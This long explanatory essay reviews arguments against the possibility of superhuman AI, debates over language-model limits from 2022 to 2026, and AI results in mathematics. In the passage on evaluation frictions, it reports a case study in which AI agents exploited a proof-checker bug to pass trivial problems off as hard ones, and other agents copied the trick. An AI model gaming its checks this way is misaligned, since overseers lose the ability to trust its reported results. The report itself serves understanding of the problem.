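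In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, made a similar criticism of the book. He distinguished two meanings of the claim that mathematics "cannot" model a complex system. It can mean that no known mathematics can do so, or that no mathematics ever could. The book's argument depends on the second meaning, but most of its evidence supports only the first. For the second, it cites eminent physicists who doubted that anyone would ever develop such mathematics. Rapaport found no proof of impossibility in the book like Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

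Rapaport also notes that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. That definition makes the third step of the argument almost automatically true, but someone must then show that the brain is complex in this sense. A complex-systems textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite instead describes such systems as algorithmic.

The second step is even more doubtful. The book says the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers want a machine that does what a mind does, by whatever method works. There is also no standard human brain to copy. People vary widely in ability, and a human-level machine only has to fall within their range.

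Engineers often build things they can't model exactly. The book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines, which people built and used without predicting exactly how the steam would move. Similarly, the developers of language models have no equations for how people talk. They wrote a learning procedure, and training produced a program that talks. Landgrebe and Smith count the result as a partial model of language.

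Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare such partial models to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. The comparison may help their opponents more, because a forecast leaves out nearly everything that happens in the atmosphere but still predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a person can by looking at the sky. A partial model can outperform people at a task if people also rely on partial models.

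People become intelligent by learning from a limited sample of a changing world. A child hears a limited amount of speech and grows up to have conversations that nobody has had before, in a world that has changed since the child learned to talk. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and say that this is what intelligence is. So their argument against human-level AI works only if brains can do something that no machine can even approximate. As materialists, they can't attribute the difference to a non-physical mind. They say instead that the brain's workings can't be modelled mathematically, which is the point in dispute.

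The argument has also led to predictions. According to Rapaport, the book said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. The first edition appeared a few months before ChatGPT. By July 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, though he distinguished this from understanding language. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that well-designed tests would show machines unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training data. AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems count against this, since those proofs were not in any training data. Landgrebe and Smith also list faults in the benchmarks developers use, but concede that a faulty test does not show that the ability is missing.

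### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a more precise argument, with a formal proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation, so they accept that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they argue that building it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could finish it in practice. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

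The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many pairs as time allows and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The task is to find a program, A, that fits in the available memory and satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

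B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. The left-hand side is the chance that the program picks a behaviour from B_s, and the fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by guessing at random. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situation descriptions get longer, but not too quickly. If *n* is the length of the descriptions, a margin of 1/n² would be acceptable, for example, but 1/2ⁿ would not. The learning method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

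This is a very low standard, and the proof is meant to show that even this is out of reach. It relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions. The proof about AI then goes as follows:

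1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves the learning problem.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and give its samples to the method as if the inputs were situations and the answers were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats guessing. If no good program exists, it can't find one. The best score therefore reveals which case is true.
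5. This would be a fast solution to a puzzle that has none, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". It may look human in casual use, but careful tests will show that it goes wrong in an enormous number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in step 2. The samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including ones that no human behaviour follows, even though the learning problem is supposed to be about human behaviour. A method could therefore be excellent at learning from people and still fail on these puzzles. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem then shows only that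 no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows that the proof would apply to tasks machines can already do. Nothing in its mathematics refers to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. They would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

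The error is similar to the one in arguments from the no-free-lunch theorem, except that this proof considers the hardest functions instead of the average. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that those functions lack. In a record of people playing chess, for instance, almost every move is legal. A learning method can also have built-in biases that suit its subject, just as some networks are designed for images.

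One could try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can follow any procedure with pencil and paper, including those for secret codes, so some human behaviour would be as hard to learn as the hardest puzzles. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the working on the paper, and becomes unnatural if they leave it out. Nobody can predict the messages of a person who encodes them with a secret random key, so people would not call a machine unintelligent for failing to.

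Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, and no theorem shows that progress towards human-level AI must continue. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. In a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which Radboud University publicised, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion that the learning task is intractable.

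Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Evolution is a physical process and it produced people, so either some physical process can produce a user of human language in a feasible amount of time, or something fantastically unlikely happened on Earth. The observation selection effect weakens this argument, as it weakens Chalmers's argument from evolution. A proof that covered every possible method would still have to address how people came to exist.

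Even a repaired theorem might have little bearing on real machines. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, points out that such results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. People and machines both get by with methods that work on the cases they encounter.

### Finding new uses for things

A third argument starts from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that general intelligence requires an ability to notice "affordances", the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. An engine block, for example, can be used as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, and knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't help anyone deduce that it can crack a coconut.

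Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm works with a fixed set of categories. It can combine them in new ways, as a child combines Lego bricks, but it can't add a category that was not at least implicit at the start. They think this is because an algorithm doesn't want anything. A living thing has to keep maintaining itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and this directs its attention to what is useful. They conclude, "Algorithms cannot jury-rig". In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend the argument to every living thing, including bacteria. They hold that organisms pick out what is relevant in a way that no algorithm can fully capture.

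This is close to Dreyfus's objection about the racehorse and the goldenrod, and it has the same weakness. It works well against a program whose author has to write down the categories. But Roli and colleagues admit that a program could discover the coconut trick if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hard corners break fragile things and that coconuts are breakable. These are general facts about objects, and a system that had learned enough of them could find many uses that nobody had listed, as a person can.

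The categories don't have to be fixed by hand either. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a 2022 robotics review, proposes a design in which a robot would learn from experience how its actions change what it senses, and use this to recognise what objects are good for (their affordances). The design is only a proposal, so it does not prove that robots can match people, but it shows that researchers can treat affordances as something to learn.

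Another part of the argument is that an AI system's outputs depend only on its inputs, not on the history of its own organisation. A LessWrong post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that language models have this kind of history in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. That answers the point about history but doesn't show that a model has needs of its own.

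It is less clear why a machine must have needs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without wanting to win, and an engineer can give a robot the goal of opening a coconut. Roli and colleagues concede that powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities" may be possible. Jaeger (2023) makes the weaker claim that true human-level AI is "extremely unlikely" with current kinds of algorithm. If "true" intelligence requires a living thing's own goals, a machine could lack it and still outperform people at nearly everything.

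### Surpassing people without resembling them

In Rapaport's account of their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue that if no machine can equal human intelligence, it follows easily that none can exceed it. This inference holds if equalling people means doing as well as they do in every area, but not if it means working or behaving as they do, because a machine might get better results in a different way.

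The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns humanlike behavior, so a response is correct under its condition only if a human might have given it. The wrong sum in Turing's sample exchange would be correct by this standard, and a machine that always added correctly might fail. An ideal move in Go would also fail if no human player would consider it. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games, so it did not have to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem, which is to learn humanlike behavior from human data.

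Someone could rewrite the theorem to be about good answers instead of human ones, but the new proof would have the same gap. It would have to show that the problems people care about are as hard as the worst ones a mathematician can construct. If some of the problems people care about were that hard, people would presumably find them hard too, and a machine could surpass people without solving them.

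Landgrebe and Smith's claim about conversation, if it were true, would be a more serious obstacle than a failure on a specially constructed Gödel statement, which could be ignored. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, and a machine that could not follow an unfamiliar conversation would be worse than people at teaching, negotiating, managing and much else. People can test whether machines have this limitation, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone has a complete mathematical model of the brain.

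## Predicted limits of language models, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, critics who doubt that smarter-than-human intelligence can be built have mostly argued about language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can write at any length by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, adjusting its weights to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means training a larger model on more data with more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as model size, data and computing power grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. If scaling stopped working, or developers could no longer afford it, language models might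 stall below the level of the best human minds. A critic who predicts this must also explain why developers could not overcome the limit by changing the design.

### Missing reasoning

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger neural networks would not be enough. He wrote that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them, and that these laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and could stop holding. He cited research in which larger models improved little at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one test, GPT-3 continued a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice by having the person drink it and die.

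Marcus thought that neural networks needed help manipulating symbols. Anyone who knows that x = y + 2 can work out x for any value of y, but a network trained on examples may do well only on similar cases. His evidence included a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program built from explicit rules beat the best neural network by three to one. He wanted researchers to combine the two approaches.

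He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to human-level AI. This narrower claim has held up better than the title. Developers did more than enlarge GPT-3 to reach today's abilities. From 2024 they trained "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. They also connected models to calculators, programming tools and proof checkers, all of which manipulate symbols exactly. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use more computing power than the original training on text. But a neural network still produces the reasoning steps, and such networks have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so deep learning did not hit a wall at reasoning.

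In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suggested in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models still had a limit, but that it now appeared on harder problems. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

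The team compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning steps. On easy puzzles, the plain versions did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones, and both versions scored close to zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models wrote fewer reasoning steps, although they had room for many more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The team suspected that Claude had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

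In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found faults in this design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also estimated that writing out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, at ten tokens per move, would take about 330,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints this solution, several models nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

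Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens and the models usually made their first mistake around the fortieth move. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few moves at a time, the model began to fail at about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and struggled only with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few routes work.

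These results are consistent with a model that has a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but makes errors when carrying out a long series of steps. That weakness is real, but it is different from the inability to reason that many readers inferred from the title of Apple's paper.

### Compounding error

LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. His slides for a September 2025 seminar, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, give a formula. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

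P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance that a 500-token answer is entirely correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66 per cent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises that chance to 61 per cent, but for a 5,000-token answer it falls below 1 per cent again. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The arithmetic in the error-compounding argument is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one.

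The result is very different if a model can recover from its errors. Suppose it still has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 10 per cent chance at each later token of getting back on track. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91 per cent, of the time. An answer therefore has a 91 per cent chance of ending on track whether it is 500 or 5,000 tokens long.

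Language models correct their own mistakes, but not reliably. A model trained only on finished, correct text gets little practice at this. Reasoning training provides some, because it rewards a correct answer even if the model made mistakes before reaching it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when told it came from someone else, but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models evidently had the ability but were not using it.

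The assumption that every token carries equal risk is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, while the rest are easy to predict from nearby words. If only 45 of the 500 tokens carry the 1 per cent risk, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.66 per cent to 64 per cent. The paper synthesises other people's findings, however, and nobody has measured the error rates for both kinds of token on the same task.

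In one respect, LeCun's formula underestimates how often language models go wrong, because their errors can cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word, but the best of those tested in this way was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not complete four.

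Sinha and colleagues also used the formula to show that a gain in accuracy that would look like stagnation on a test of short questions can let a model manage tasks ten times as long. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 693.

Engineers can also add error correction outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they sent a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, a separate request containing only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. They repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted,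 since these were often wrong. The system made every move correctly.

If a model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). The table applies this formula to a model with LeCun's 1 per cent error rate, here counted per step.

| Votes needed to win | Chance of no errors in 500 steps | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
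|---|---|---|
| No voting | 0.66% | Practically zero |
| Ahead by 2 | 95% | Practically zero |
| Ahead by 3 | 99.95% | 34% |
| Ahead by 4 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

GPT-4.1-mini was wrong only about once in a thousand short answers, so a lead of three votes was enough. The method requires a task that divides into small steps, and it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the experiment did not test whether the model could find one itself. But the result refutes the claim that a small, steady error rate must ruin any long piece of work.

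### Data, power, chips and money

Even if scaling works, developers need more resources each year to continue it, including more text. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that training would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues, who rely on that work, also expect high-quality text to run out this decade.

Language models can also learn from data other than human text. LeCun's slides compare the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a language model with the 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes that reach a child through the eyes by the age of four, which he takes as a reason to train on video. Models can also produce data for their successors. If developers simply train each model on the last one's output, quality stops improving and can get worse. A better method is to let a model search for longer than usual, keep the best answers it finds, and train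 the next model to give such answers without the longer search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, became superhuman in much this way. The method works best when a computer can tell which answers are good, as in games, mathematics and programming. A shortage of human text is therefore likely to matter more in subjects such as history or management, where checking an answer takes judgement.

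Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They get this figure by multiplying three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers have spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

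Of the three trends, growth in spending looks hardest to sustain. A budget of $10 billion that grew 2.5-fold every year would reach about $95 trillion after ten years, most of what the world now produces annually. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. A thousandfold increase would then take five years instead of three. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten.

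This may be too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a frozen budget would limit those. Cheaper computing power also doesn't automatically produce new abilities. If, pessimistically, each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth brings one step a year, and fourfold annual growth brings one about every 20 months. A halt in spending growth would therefore slow progress considerably but not end it.

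Electricity and chips could limit developers before money does. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that power would be the tightest constraint on training up to 2030 but would still allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Moving data also becomes harder as models grow, because chips spend more time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so adding chips helps less. Developers have eased both problems with designs that use only a small part of the network for each token. These constraints affect how fast developers can scale, but nobody has shown that superintelligence needs more power or chips than people could ever supply.

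### Learning on the job

Training sets a model's weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything the model learns while working must fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and is lost when a new session begins. Bostrom told Business Insider in 2026, as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that using current AI is like working with a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

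After a year in a job, a colleague knows which shortcuts cause trouble and which customer will complain, and has probably never written most of it down. Engineers can let a model keep notes and look them up later. This helps, but a model can have notes about a skill and still lack the skill.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which changes to the weights that store new information damage what those weights stored before. Much of the work in 2026 is on improving memory outside the weights, to avoid this problem. Genewein and colleagues describe searchable stores of past material, forms of working memory, and networks that can handle much longer texts. A standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation.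 In some newer designs, the computation only doubles.

Developers also train new models partly on how people used the old ones. This is a slow form of learning on the job, and it works better for skills that many users need than for the habits of a single office.

The lack of continual learning is a more serious gap than failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because a system that can't improve with practice will be worse than people at any work that takes months to learn well. Genewein and colleagues count it among the large open problems, but think developers may solve it by adding to present systems instead of replacing them. Brains learn new things without losing most of the old ones, and no critic has given a reason an artificial network could not.

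### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues go on to ask how AI might get from the human level to superintelligence. They describe four routes, which developers could follow at the same time:

- **Scaling.** Developers give human-level systems more computing power, so that they run faster, in greater numbers or with larger networks.
- **New paradigms.** Researchers find a different kind of network, hardware or training. This route is the hardest to forecast.
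- **Groups of agents.** Many human-level systems work together as a collective superintelligence.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** This is Good's loop, in which AI designs better AI.

The third route matters to critics who expect individual systems to stall near the human level, because growing computing power would still allow millions of copies. Whether the copies would work well together is uncertain. Copies of a small model solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by voting. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini try to solve the puzzle by talking to each other, the pair did worse than one copy alone. The pair began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

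The DeepMind team also lists seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, with possible ways around each.

| Friction | Why it might hold AI back | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material for training | Simulations, practice and the best output of existing models |
| Money and natural resources | Spending, chips and energy cannot keep growing | Income from AI, and more efficient hardware and algorithms |
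| Limits of present neural networks | Large trained networks may never reach the human level | Additions to the present design, or a new one |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI may only recombine concepts that people already have | Learning from raw data and experiments, or large groups of systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a quick way to score general ability above the human level | Tests that AI writes, or open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
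| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

To illustrate the abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as it has now, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but no person with the same library would have done so either. The theory took generations of people who made new measurements as well as studying earlier work. A fairer comparison would let many copies of the model run experiments for a long time. If new concepts do depend on experiments, the barrier would affect how fast superhuman science could advance more than whether it is possible.

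The evaluation problem has already appeared on a small scale. The DeepMind team describes a 2026 case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers trained the next generation of agents on scores like these, the agents would get better at cheating rather than at mathematics. People can still spot such tricks in work they understand, but this will be harder once the work is beyond them.

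For harder research, the team estimates how quickly AI could supply the 18-fold increase in effort that was needed to sustain Moore's law. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, though they too would have to wait for experiments.

### What experts expect

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues similarly report a "relatively broad consensus" in 2026 that present methods, even with reasoning and tools, fall short of that level. But they expect researchers to look for the missing pieces, and name several that large teams are already working on. A person can therefore doubt that scaling is enough and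 still expect superintelligence.

Larger surveys have asked when such AI will arrive, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues note that one group of researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before. The researchers answered in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

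A common reply to any list of obstacles is that AI researchers keep overcoming them. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that computers could hardly tell a cat from a car until 2012, could not beat the best Go players until 2016, and wrote poor text until about 2020. In July 2025 it named long-term memory and consistent planning as the current weaknesses, and predicted that researchers would overcome those too. But examples of success are easy to pick in hindsight. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, but Marcus wrote in 2022 that it had not replaced a single one.

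The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected a longer wait, and in 2025 gave AI's lack of continual learning as a main reason. In November 2026, Patel announced a shorter forecast, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

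Patel and Erdil disagree about when smarter-than-human intelligence could arrive, not about whether it can be built. Marcus's latest objections are also partly about timing. According to The Week, he doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, and says that if there is one, it will not come this decade.

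## Where machines have and have not passed human experts by December 2026

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), the computer evaluated 200 million positions a second and used a huge library of chess knowledge that its programmers had built in. In 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned much of its skill by playing, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Neither program could do anything but play its game. Critics rightly said that a machine can be superhuman at a board game without being generally intelligent, and for about twenty years that was enough to answer anyone who cited games as evidence for superintelligence.

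That answer is weaker now. During 2026, AI systems matched or beat experts at several very different kinds of work, though they still failed at many jobs that ordinary freelancers complete. People helped much more with some of these results than with others, which affects how much each result shows about what machines can do.

### Mathematics and computer science

Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If he was right, prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. This conjecture, called the Riemann hypothesis, became the most famous open problem in mathematics, and many other results depend on it.

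In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the process it improved a decades-old result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the improved result. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Experienced forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

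On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he says is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

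The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison seems fair, since the proof is evidence that Claude could do mathematics its expert partner could not, but not that it could have chosen the approach alone.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several independent programs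 then checked the proof itself.

On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of his own proof of the hypothesis after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, said it was credible and had no major gaps. If Masullo's proof is correct, the hypothesis was within human ability, and the advantage of working with Claude was mostly speed.

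Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables work similarly, and a 13-by-13 table gives more than six billion products to add or subtract. There is a quick method for determinants, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for permanents, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n*-by-*n* table grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

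The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains Anthropic's result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a constant in the exponent, the number of steps must be at least:

n^((log n)^(1/3))

With logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 2 when *n* is 256 and 3 when *n* is about 134 million. It grows extremely slowly but without limit, so it eventually passes any fixed power. Anthropic's paper names Claude as its author, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that an internal research model discovered the result. People seem to have played a smaller part in this result than in the Riemann proof.

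AI has also disproved an assumption that many theorists had held since 1999. They assumed that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they derived many other results from this. In October 2026 OpenAI proved them wrong by giving a faster method. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, two researchers soon wrote simpler versions of the proof, so people can follow this proof. The advance is only theoretical, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

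Machines still fail at most of the open problems they attempt. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 problems. *Open No More* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, reports that this was under 10 per cent of the problems the AI had been given, so it must have been given more than 3,700. No mathematician could solve 372 major open problems in a lifetime, so the AI could be far ahead of people even with a success rate below 10 per cent. But the successes are a selected sample, and they do not show that the AI will solve the next problem it is given.

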